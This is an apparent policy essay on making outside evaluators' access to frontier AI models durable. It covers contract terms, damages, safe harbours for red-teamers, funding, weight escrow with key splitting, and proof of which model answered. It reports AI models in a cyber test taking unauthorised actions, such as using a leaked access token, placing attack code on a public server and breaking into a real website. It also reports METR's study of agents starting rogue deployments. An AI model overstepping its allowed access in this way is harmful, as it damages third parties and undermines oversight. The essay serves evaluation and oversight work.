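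The letter lists Transluce, SecureBio and METR as early adopters of AEF-1, which METR applied in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. All three are evaluators, which limits what the standard can do. An evaluator can promise to report its working conditions, but it can't promise that a developer will keep the accounts open.

The letter sets no minimum term, notice period or list of grounds for ending access. Its closest provision is a request that companies not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. An evaluator could cite that request if a company revoked access the day after a critical report, but would struggle to prove retaliation if the company just let the agreement expire.

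In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 can't stop developers from using future access to pressure evaluators. He imagines Andy, an evaluator assessing a company he founded with his sister. She offers him a lucrative job there, and he worries that he would lose both the job and the next invitation if he wrote a harsh report. No specific question on the checklist would reveal either problem.

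Some of Bak-Coleman's real examples are milder. One member of METR's team for the November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about working for the company at the same time. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't rule out the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

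Bak-Coleman is right that the checklist should ask about recent jobs and pending offers. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Stricter disclosure rules would also leave a developer with fewer undisclosed ties to cite when it wants to drop a critic.

### Limiting when access can end

A contract could give an evaluator access for all of 2027 and renew for another year unless one side gives 90 days' notice. To prevent renewal, the developer would have to give notice by 2 October, a step that people can see and ask about. A year is also long enough to cover several models.

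This clause fails if the developer routinely gives notice every September and then renegotiates, which leaves the evaluator as anxious as before. The developer could also keep to the term while gradually reducing what the evaluator can see. The contract should therefore define access by a standard the developer can't easily narrow, such as whatever its own risk team can see. Apollo's dispute with OpenAI shows the risk of an agreement that promises access to "selected" models.

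A fixed term offers little protection if the contract also allows termination "for convenience", a standard commercial phrase that means for any reason or none. A durable contract would allow termination only on listed grounds, such as a serious security breach, disclosure of secrets, a hidden conflict of interest or a binding legal order. American law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, but courts rarely use it to override a clear right to terminate at will.

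The contract should make the developer prove to a neutral party that it has grounds for withdrawing access. Accepting a vague ground such as "security concerns" would defeat the purpose. The remedy should also match the problem. If one evaluator has been negotiating for a job at the company, the developer can ask for that person's replacement without removing the whole team.

Notice and transition periods give the evaluator time to finish its current tests and hand over to a successor. A developer can't be expected to keep a dangerous test running for another 30 days, so it needs the right to suspend access immediately. That right could cover only the affected work and lapse after five working days unless a neutral person extended it. After AISI's accident in July, for example, a developer could have used such a clause to stop only the cyber tests.

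A notice period does not guarantee cooperation. The company's staff may stop answering questions once they know the evaluator is leaving, and the evaluator would have trouble proving that the staff had slowed down on purpose.

### Keeping the right to report

Many contracts have a survival clause, which lists the duties that continue after the contract ends, almost always including confidentiality. An evaluator's rights to publish and to disclose limits need to survive too. Otherwise, a developer that expects a bad report could end the agreement first and still hold the evaluator to secrecy.

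The right to publish is much less useful if the evidence is on the developer's computers when access ends. The contract should let the evaluator finish its report from its own notes and a sealed copy of the data it used. Arranging for someone to hold that copy is partly a technical problem.

A list of protected interests is not enough to limit redactions. The Forum's list includes intellectual property, which could cover much of an AI developer's work. Anthropic might have been able to justify most of its redactions to METR's November assessment on that ground alone. A neutral referee, cleared to read the full report, could require the developer to justify each redaction, then rule on it within a fixed time, such as five working days. The referee might let the developer remove an exact figure only if it gives a range instead.

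A referee whom the developer picks and pays may be too lenient toward the developer, and few people both understand frontier AI and have no ties to the companies or evaluators. A referee should also let the developer respond on matters of fact. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct errors without gaining influence over the conclusions.

METR's pilot shows how weak an evaluator's terms can be when it depends on companies' goodwill. In early 2026, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It found that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but until they had approved some of their own information for it, any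 of them could withdraw without METR disclosing it.

METR says its need for good working relationships influenced this design. It also had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main question. METR deserves credit for admitting this, and the option to leave may have persuaded cautious companies to join. But outsiders can't know whether a fifth company started the pilot and then left.

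A contract could require automatic public notice if access ended or narrowed. A third party would publish the fact within a few days, so the evaluator wouldn't have to decide whether complaining was worth the risk. American company law has a similar rule for financial auditors. A public company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements between them. It must also ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with this account, and file the letter publicly.

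Brundage and colleagues think audit findings should state the assumptions they depend on and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. If continued access were one of those assumptions, a developer that dropped its evaluator would lose any favourable report it had been showing to customers.

Notices would be less effective if they were too frequent or too vague. People would learn to ignore a registry that reported every expired password, and they couldn't tell from a bare statement that "access has changed" whether to worry. The notice should give the developer's reason for the change and the evaluator's reply, without naming an unreleased model.

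### What a court would do

Courts usually award money for a broken contract, so an evaluator that sues over lost access may not get it back. American and English judges order someone to perform a contract only when money would be an inadequate remedy, and they are especially reluctant to do so if they would have to supervise the performance. In 1997 Britain's House of Lords refused to make the Safeway supermarket chain reopen a loss-making shop in Sheffield, although its lease required it to keep the shop open. An order to let evaluators work among a developer's engineers for six months could raise similar problems.

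A judge is more likely to grant a narrow order, such as one telling a developer to reactivate six accounts for ten days, than an order to cooperate fully with an investigation. The parties can improve the chances of such an order by describing the access in concrete terms in the contract and stating that money would not be an adequate remedy, although a judge isn't bound by that statement.

The parties could choose private arbitration instead, but even emergency arbitration may be slow for AI testing. The International Chamber of Commerce's rules give an emergency arbitrator up to 15 days to make an order, while Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. A referee both sides appointed in advance could decide much sooner, and a court could enforce the decision if the developer ignored it.

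Ordinary damages would hardly deter a frontier developer, because they compensate for financial loss, and an evaluator that takes no fee may have lost little more than wasted salaries. The harm falls mostly on the public, which isn't a party to the contract.

The two sides can deal with this by agreeing in advance on a sum owed for a breach, but courts may refuse to enforce a sum that is meant to punish. American courts ask whether the sum was a reasonable estimate of harm that would be difficult to prove. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, generally upholds such clauses between businesses unless they were unreasonable when the parties signed. English law is more flexible. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park because the operator had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces, even though it had lost no money. An evaluator could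 argue that it has a legitimate interest in finishing its tests.

If the $60 million went to METR when a developer ended its access, METR would have a reason to provoke the developer and would break its own rule against taking developers' money. Paying the sum to an independent fund for AI testing would avoid both problems, but the developer could then argue more easily that the clause was a punishment rather than compensation.

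#### When the government gives the order

A contract can't require a developer to break the law. Under American contract law, a government order can excuse a party that complies in good faith, and most large contracts include a clause to that effect. A developer that shut out foreign evaluators because of an export directive like the one in June would therefore probably owe them nothing.

It is less clear whether an informal government request would excuse a developer from its contract. During the Vietnam War, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because officials had pressed the company, often informally, to put military orders first. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that such pressure could count as an act of government under the contract, and overturned a jury's award to Eastern of about $24.5 million. A developer could make the same argument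 about the White House's request concerning AISI if it had promised AISI access in a contract with similar wording.

The evaluator can ask for narrower wording that would excuse the developer only for a written, legally binding order, and only as far as the order requires. The developer would have to tell the evaluator about the order where the law allowed, let staff the order does not cover keep working, and restore access when the order ended. A developer may still prefer paying damages to defying a government that can hurt it in other ways.

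### When would damages deter a developer?

A developer that cares only about its own costs will keep an evaluator if

**chance of enforcement × agreed damages + cost to reputation > gain from ending access**

In a hypothetical case, a developer expects that continued testing would lead to a bad report and a two-week delay, and it would gain $50 million by ending the testing. The contract sets damages at $60 million, and bad publicity would cost another $10 million. If the developer thinks it has a 90% chance of having to pay the damages, its expected cost is 0.9 × 60 + 10, or $64 million, so it keeps the evaluator. If it thinks the chance is below about 67%, it gains by ending the testing, because 0.67 × 60 + 10 is roughly 50.

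If the evaluator can't afford a long lawsuit, or wants to be invited back, the chance of enforcement might be only 10%. The developer's expected cost would then fall to $16 million. Damages would have to exceed $400 million to deter the developer, and a court is much more likely to strike out a sum that large.

| Invented case (amounts in $ millions) | Chance of enforcement | Agreed damages | Reputation | Expected cost | Gain | Does the developer end access? |
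|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely enforcement | 90% | 60 | 10 | 64 | 50 | No |
| Unlikely enforcement | 10% | 60 | 10 | 16 | 50 | Yes |
| Very large damages that a court would probably void | 5% | 400 | 10 | 30 | 50 | Yes |
| No damages, but a public notice and a surviving right to publish | 0% | 0 | 30 | 30 | 25 | No |

The damages in the third case are more than six times as large as in the first, but they deter less. The FDA's unpaid fines for missing trial results are a real example of a large penalty with almost no chance of enforcement.

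In the last case, the terms deter withdrawal without relying on a court. A public notice raises the cost to the developer's reputation from $10 million to $30 million. The evaluator also keeps the right to publish after access ends, which halves the developer's gain because ending access no longer hides what the evaluator has already found. The developer still gets to launch two weeks earlier, but that alone isn't worth enough to justify ending access.

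Damage to a developer's reputation is the least certain figure in the calculation. The low rate of documented responses in the Belfer Center's study suggests that developers' reputations don't usually suffer much when they ignore a finding. Dropping an evaluator may do more damage because it makes a simpler news story than a technical finding does, but nobody has measured this.

Heavy damages could also discourage a developer from suspending a test that really was unsafe, or from inviting an evaluator in at all. Since no law yet makes developers sign these contracts, an evaluator that demands $400 million will probably get no contract. Evaluators should bargain first for the notice and the right to publish, which are easier for an honest developer to accept.

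### Researchers who have no contract

Many people who find flaws in AI models use ordinary accounts. Their only agreement with the developer is the terms of service, which generally forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A researcher who shows that a model will explain how to make a weapon may therefore have broken those terms.

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if the researchers acted in good faith and followed rules for disclosing flaws. Because companies might favour friendly researchers, the paper suggested letting universities or other independent bodies approve people in advance, or giving researchers an independent appeal after a suspension. More than 100 researchers signed a letter in support.

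The right to appeal an account closure matters more than it may seem to. Lawsuits are rare and public, but an automated system can close an account in seconds, and the company may not know whether the user was a criminal or an academic researcher.

Companies have since adopted parts of the idea. The widest promise is in the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories agree not to retaliate against qualifying evaluators of released models. In January 2026, HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI testing that companies can choose to adopt. Anthropic and OpenAI have also paid outsiders to break their safeguards. These bounty programmes clearly permit testing, but sometimes on restrictive terms. For example, OpenAI's 2025 bounty for biological safeguards required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

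Experts at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton called for legal protection for outside evaluators, according to Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. Brundage and colleagues support a "targeted" version that applies only to researchers who follow established best practices. That condition is sensible, because a blanket promise could protect someone who copied users' data or published a working attack without warning. It also requires someone to judge good faith, and under most company policies that is still the company.

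#### The copyright exemption

American copyright law adds a separate risk because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and one protects good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for a new exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models.

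The Librarian refused that October, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register took the researchers' concerns seriously but found that their main obstacles, such as closed accounts, came from companies' control of their own platforms and not from Section 1201. She was probably right about most cases, since an exemption from copyright law wouldn't make a company reopen an account. Some tests of AI security may still fall under the older exemption, but a researcher studying racial bias can't count on it. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

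Even a good safe harbour gives researchers less than a contract does. It lets them keep using a product, with its filters on, for as long as the company sells it, which is still a useful backup for an evaluator that loses privileged access.

### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays?

An evaluator can lose its funding as well as its access. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement by refusing fees. Operational independence is harder for any embedded team, which can't work without the company's computers.

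Most leading non-profit evaluators rely on donors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic money "unpredictable and insufficient" and proposes that frontier companies pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund. Under this plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would convene its founding members and provide the initial funding.

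Pooling companies' payments in one fund weakens any single company's threat to stop paying. If six companies paid equal shares and one left, an evaluator that relied entirely on the fund would lose about 17% of its income, rather than potentially all of it. But an industry body is a poor choice to run the fund, because all six companies might dislike the same strict evaluator and could jointly cut its funding.

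The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, as an alternative to vendors that the companies select. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* adds that no single funder should be essential to any evaluator and that companies should hold no seats on evaluators' boards. The proposals conflict somewhat, since a clearinghouse that controls both accreditation and money could become essential to the evaluators it funds. Brundage and colleagues would separate some of these powers by creating an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation under government-approved standards.

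| Who selects and pays | Who can drop the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does both | The developer | The evaluator needs repeat business |
| The developer selects, donors pay | The developer can end access and the donors can end funding | Donors may have ties to the industry or change their priorities |
| A pooled fund selects, developers pay | The fund, though a developer may still refuse entry | The industry may control the fund |
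| A regulator selects, developers pay compulsory fees | The regulator | A hostile government can pick weak evaluators or stop sending any |

A pooled fund can't by itself give evaluators access to a developer's models, so its members would have to agree to admit whichever evaluator it assigned. A company could still leave the fund, but rejecting a system that its competitors had accepted is harder to explain than changing a supplier. A regulator that sends examiners, as American bank regulators do, can compel a company to admit them.

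Paying in advance would help under any of these arrangements. If a developer or fund deposits a year's budget with a third party in January, the evaluator can keep its staff through December even if it loses support partway through the year. A fee that is due whether or not the developer uses the service is also harder to attack in court as a penalty, because it is the contract price and doesn't depend on a breach. The evaluator would still need access to the models to make much use of the money, and by the autumn it would be worrying about the next year's budget.

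### The February dispute under a strong contract

In the earlier example, the developer closes an evaluator's accounts on Monday 1 February 2027, a week before launch and halfway through the test, without giving a reason. If the contract contained all of these clauses, the developer would have no right to end access without citing a listed ground.

A third party publishes the notice on Tuesday. The referee, whom both sides appointed when they signed, hears them on Wednesday and rules on Thursday that the developer has shown no valid ground. If the developer accepts the ruling, the evaluator has lost most of a week, and the contract extends the test by the number of days lost. The added days fall after the launch unless the developer agrees to delay it.

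If the developer refuses, the evaluator can ask a court for an urgent order to reopen the accounts, though the order might not come before Monday. Meanwhile, the evaluator can send its partial findings to the referee for the five-day review of redactions and publish them about a week after the launch. The developer also owes the agreed damages, if a court upholds them.

If the Commerce Department had issued a directive on 1 February, the developer could lawfully have kept the accounts closed for as long as the directive lasted. The evaluator could still have published what it found in the first half of the test and explained why it never carried out the second half.

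## Technical arrangements: secure rooms, escrowed weights and proof of which model was tested

Even under that strong contract, the developer could close an evaluator's accounts before any dispute was resolved. A frontier model runs on servers that its developer owns or rents, and an evaluator's access is permission to send requests to those servers. Whoever runs the servers can disable the account, slow it down or connect it to a different model. A cloud company that rents out the servers could do the same, and so could a government with power over either company. Encryption can hide a model from the people who run the servers, but it can't prevent them from cutting off access.

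Technology can protect an evaluator from losing access only if someone other than the developer holds the weights and has machines to run them. Other technical measures can still help by making access safer, which gives developers fewer good reasons to refuse it.

### A secure room at the developer

In the simplest design, the developer puts the model on locked-down machines with no outside connection, in a guarded room. Evaluators pass a security check, leave their phones outside and load their test programs. The developer inspects anything the evaluators want to take away. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use review rooms, escorts and staff screening.

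In a secure enclave, the processor keeps part of its memory encrypted while working on it, so even the machine's operator can't read what is there. An evaluator could run secret test questions on weights it can't copy, and the developer couldn't learn the questions and train the next model to pass them. Enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations.

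These measures matter most for deep access. RUSI rates the ability to read a model's internals as a high risk for theft and accidental exposure, and the ability to change them as the most dangerous kind of access. To protect against theft, it recommends enclaves and "no-export environments", which stop files from leaving. The main drawback is that staff must spend time escorting visitors and checking their results.

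A secure room helps an evaluator gain access to a model, and it weakens a later claim that the access had to end for security reasons. It does not prevent the developer from ending that access.

### A copy on someone else's computers

The developer could instead send a government laboratory or a neutral institute an encrypted copy of the model's weights, along with the software and filters the model needs. The site's staff would install everything, check that the copy gives the same answers as the original and then disconnect it from the developer. After that, only the site's operator or its government could switch the copy off.

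Evaluators could also keep studying a version after the developer replaced it. If AISI had held Mythos 5 on its own servers, it could have continued its investigation through any dispute with Anthropic or the US government, though it would still have lacked Mythos 5.1.

This kind of installation has a precedent, though not for independent evaluation. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three American weapons laboratories.

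A government could afford the computers. Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta has released, has about 400 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 400 gigabytes, which fits on eight H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, running a copy all year would cost about $210,000. A frontier model could need several times as many chips, and guarding it properly would probably cost more than running it.

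The main objection is theft, because nobody can get stolen weights back. In 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. RUSI classes this as accidental exposure and blames human error, technical error and weak protections. A guarded site would be much safer than copies on many researchers' machines, but every extra site gives thieves another target.

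### Weights in escrow

Escrow means leaving an asset with a third party, who must release it when agreed conditions are met. Software buyers have long used it to make sure they can get a program's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. None of the published terms at Anthropic or OpenAI provides for it, so for evaluators it is a proposal. It could work like this:

1. Before releasing a model, the developer encrypts the weights and filters and gives the encrypted file to at least two hosts with suitable computers.
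2. It splits the key into shares and gives one to each of several holders, such as universities, institutes and government bodies in different countries.
3. A host unlocks the file once inside an enclave, to confirm that it contains a working model.
4. If the developer later ends an evaluator's access, a referee decides whether it had a valid ground.
5. If it had none, the holders send their shares to a host, which unlocks the model and lets the evaluator continue.

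Without the third step, the developer could deposit an incomplete file, by mistake or on purpose, and nobody would notice until someone needed the file.

#### Splitting the key

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can rebuild it. For a toy example with five holders and three needed, let the key be 5. The developer picks a random curve that has the value 5 at zero, such as

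**f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x²**

It gives the holders the curve's values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 19, 32, 49 and 70. Any three of these points determine the curve, and therefore the key. Infinitely many curves of this kind pass through any two points, each with a different value at zero. Real systems use very large numbers and clock arithmetic, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, already uses this method. Seven people hold shares of a recovery key, and five of them would be needed to use it.

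If any *k* of the *n* holders can unlock the weights together, access survives *w* withdrawals as long as *k* is at most *n* − *w*. The weights are safe from *c* colluding holders if *k* is greater than *c*. For example, with five holders and three needed, three can still unlock the model if the other two refuse, but two dishonest holders can't.

Suppose two of the five holders are under the same government, which can order both to refuse or both to hand over their shares.

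| Shares needed, out of five | Withdrawals survived | Colluding holders resisted | Can that government unlock the model alone? | Can it block access alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | No | No |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | No | Yes |

Three is the only threshold at which this government can neither unlock the weights nor block access to them on its own. Even then, all three other holders must cooperate if the government orders its two to refuse, and it has to win over only one more holder if it orders them to hand over their shares. In general, a government that controls *g* of the *n* shares can neither unlock nor block if the threshold *k* is greater than *g* and at most *n* − *g*. This is possible only when *n* is more than twice *g*. If a third holder came under the same government, there would have to be at least seven holders in all.

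Ties between holders also make accidental failure more likely. If each of the five holders has an independent 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to help, an escrow that needs three of the five shares fails about 0.9% of the time. If two of the holders always act together, it fails about 2.8% of the time. Spreading the holders across five cities gives less protection than it seems to if one court can give orders to several of them.

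#### What escrow costs

Escrowed weights are safer than a running copy until someone unlocks them, because a thief would need both the encrypted file and three shares. Escrow also costs less, since the hosts can use their computers for other work in the meantime. But the hosts would have to free up those computers quickly after a ruling, and gathering the shares could take days.

Once a host has unlocked the weights, their security depends entirely on that host, because it could keep a copy and nobody could lock the model up again. Hosts would still need their own secure rooms or enclaves, so escrow supplements those designs.

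The United States government might also forbid a developer to send weights abroad, even in encrypted form, or order American holders to withhold their shares of the decryption key. Three foreign holders and a foreign host could technically still unlock a model they already had. But an American developer that had helped arrange this might be in serious trouble at home, so few would agree without their government's approval.

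### Remote access that limits what leaves

In the last design, the developer keeps the weights and the evaluator reaches the model through software. The evaluator sends in a test program, which runs alongside the model and can use its activations or gradients. The software returns only approved results, such as scores or short extracts, and keeps a log. Charnock and colleagues call this structured access and say it could allow some white-box methods without the developer handing over the weights.

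Much of the cost of remote access is the one-time cost of building the interface, which falls on the developer. Adding an evaluator after that, even one in another country, is fairly cheap. Simple remote access is already the usual way to test a model, while deeper remote access is mostly a subject of research.

Remote access carries smaller security risks than providing a copy of the model, but some remain. A patient tester can use the model's answers to train an imitation of it, which RUSI counts as a form of theft. Stolen passwords and keys are a danger with every kind of access. Remote access is also the easiest of the four to withdraw, since the developer only has to disable an account.

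### Is the tested model the one in use?

An evaluator with a secure account may still be testing a different model from the one the company serves. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, observes that an outside evaluator has no way to confirm that the two are the same. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, writes that outsiders also can't confirm that a published test transcript is complete (Tang, *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, 2026).

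#### Fingerprints and attestation

The easiest check uses a fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole file of weights. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different code. If the fingerprint of a host's copy matches the one the developer publishes at release, the two files are the same. But this doesn't show which file the developer's servers are using.

An evaluator can test whether a reply came from a particular model by rerunning that model on the same input and comparing the results. Song (2026) explains in *FlashProve-Next* that such checks need the weights, the full input and the random seed used to choose the words, none of which an ordinary customer has. An evaluator at a site with its own copy would have the weights, so the developer would only have to disclose the full input and seed for a sample of replies.

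Hardware attestation avoids disclosing the weights. A chip signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and the evaluator checks the signature against the chip maker's records. Google already uses attestation in its Private AI Compute service, but a design by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs was a research sketch, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Song points out that the evaluator has to trust the chip maker's keys and software, and that the method works only on certain chips.

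#### Provable inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype for producing such proofs, on 2 November. The provider first publishes a commitment, a small file that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. The provider can then attach a proof to a reply showing that those weights produced it, and anyone with the commitment can check the proof.

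Pogorelec gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Making proofs takes at least 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, so no company is likely to prove every reply.

An evaluator would need proof of which model was used for only a sample of the replies. Suppose a developer secretly uses a weaker model for 5% of 10,000 test replies. If the evaluator picks 60 at random after receiving all the replies, the chance that none of the 60 came from the weaker model is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Checking the 60 proofs would take 17 minutes.

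FlashProve is not ready for this job, though. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, reports that by default each proof checks only one token, so a substitute model would pass whenever it chose the same token. Another option checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. A second problem is that FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. In tests on two sets of text, this version and the ordinary model differed in their top choice of token 6.8% and 9.4% of the time. An honest company that serves the ordinary version might therefore be unable to prove some of its own replies genuine.

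The alternatives have other gaps. Solberg's system proves whole replies, but about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so for now it suits only open models. Song's system works with the ordinary version of a model, but under its default settings a provider could skip almost half the computation and still pass. In *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic calls its own work "intermediate progress". Pogorelec adds that Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its computer-checked protocol and its running code all match.

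#### Hidden filters

In June 2026, critics complained that undisclosed filters on Claude Fable 5 had spoiled outside evaluations of the model. A hidden filter can make a dangerous model look harmless, because the evaluator may mistake a blocked or altered answer for the model's own.

Proof of which weights a company uses would only partly settle such a complaint. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so their fingerprints would match, but Fable's filters pass risky cyber requests to an older model. An inference proof should expose that switch, because the reply came from different weights. It could easily miss a filter that cuts an answer off halfway, since Solberg notes that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a complete, shorter one. Song's system doesn't cover separate filter models unless the provider also commits to them.

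As a simpler remedy, developers can already tell evaluators that a filter is on, mark every reply it affected and let them repeat the test with it off. They can do this without describing how the filter works, which they may want to keep secret because attackers could use the description.

### The security case for restriction

Evaluators have also had security failures, including the theft of one of METR's keys. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (August 2026) described failures at two outside testers.

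Two of the 19 unauthorised actions in AISI's July accident involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The OpenAI model used a GitHub access token that another company's model had left in public view, and it put attack code on a server that the public internet could reach. AISI had named the systems that were off limits but had not explicitly told the models how they could use the internet. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began on 25 July, and staff contained the problem within about an hour.

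The other case involved Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The made-up name of a target matched a real website, and a model broke into the site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

A room with no outside connection would have prevented both accidents, but it would also have made AISI's test less realistic, since real attackers download tools from the internet. These cases justify strict containment for cyber tests, but they are a poor reason to keep an evaluator from reading monitoring records or interviewing staff.

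Keeping outsiders away wouldn't remove the danger either. The Hugging Face break-in happened during one of OpenAI's own tests, which OpenAI deliberately ran without its usual deployment safeguards.

In August, OpenAI promised to review how it approves internet access and weakened safeguards for outside testers, what isolation and monitoring it expects, and when a test must stop. It did not announce stricter rules. Agreed stopping rules could make access more durable. If a contract says that unexpected traffic halts a cyber test until the tester has fixed the cause, the developer has less excuse to end the whole relationship.

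#### RUSI's recommendations

RUSI wants developers and evaluators to agree on common names for levels of access and shared standards for granting, monitoring and revoking it. It also wants them to share information about security incidents and update the risk ratings as evidence comes in. Evaluators should ask only for the access their test needs, and developers should make it technically hard to extract anything more.

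The paper argues against blanket limits and for matching the protection to the risk, although it might be expected to favour restriction because Google supported the project. It says that some of the threats it describes are hypothetical and that its ratings are only indicative. Many of its examples of harm come from outside model evaluation.

RUSI lists "access persistence", meaning accounts that stay open after the approved period, as a risk, and recommends that credentials expire automatically. This is sound security, because a thief could use a forgotten account. But if an evaluator's account expires every week, the developer can end access by not renewing it. The account should expire when the contract ends, with a new key issued automatically each week until then.

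RUSI also suggests that evaluators pass a security assessment before they get access. A developer that ran its own assessment could fail a critic and cite security as the reason. A single certificate from an outside body, accepted by every developer, would be harder to misuse and would save small evaluators a lot of work.

### Who could still end access, and what stays out of reach

| Design | Who can end access | How fast | What the evaluator keeps | Status |
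|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure room or enclave | The developer or its government | Minutes | Results it was allowed to take out | OpenAI's pilots use a secure environment; enclaves for large models are still developing |
| Copy elsewhere | The site's operator or its government | Minutes | Use of that version while the site allows it | In use for American government science; a proposal for independent evaluators |
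| Escrow | Enough key holders, or every host | At once, by refusing | Use of the deposited version after a favourable ruling | Proposal |
| Limited remote access | The developer or its government | Seconds | Results already returned | Simple forms are common; deeper ones are mostly research |

None of these designs limits the grounds for ending access. The contract or the law has to set those limits, and the referee in an escrow needs them to reach a decision.

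A deposited copy also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 after about ten weeks, and a developer in a dispute could stop making deposits. To cover models used only internally, developers would have to deposit them before that use begins. An inference proof shows that a particular model produced a reply, but not whether the company has a more capable one.

Training records are harder to place in escrow than weights because they grow every day and contain many of the company's secrets. Apollo would need the records to judge whether training had rewarded subversion. An outside archive could receive them automatically, but evaluators would have to trust the developer's systems to send everything.

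Escrow can't preserve an evaluator's ability to interview the company's staff. Even an evaluator with a perfect copy of a model would need an engineer to explain why a monitor was off, and the engineer might not answer once the company had ended the relationship.

A government can seize or switch off any computer on its territory. Keeping copies of the weights and key holders in several countries makes it harder for any one state to cut off evaluators' access, but most of the hosts able to run a frontier model may be in the same few countries. The newest model will almost always be on the developer's own servers, within reach of the developer's government.
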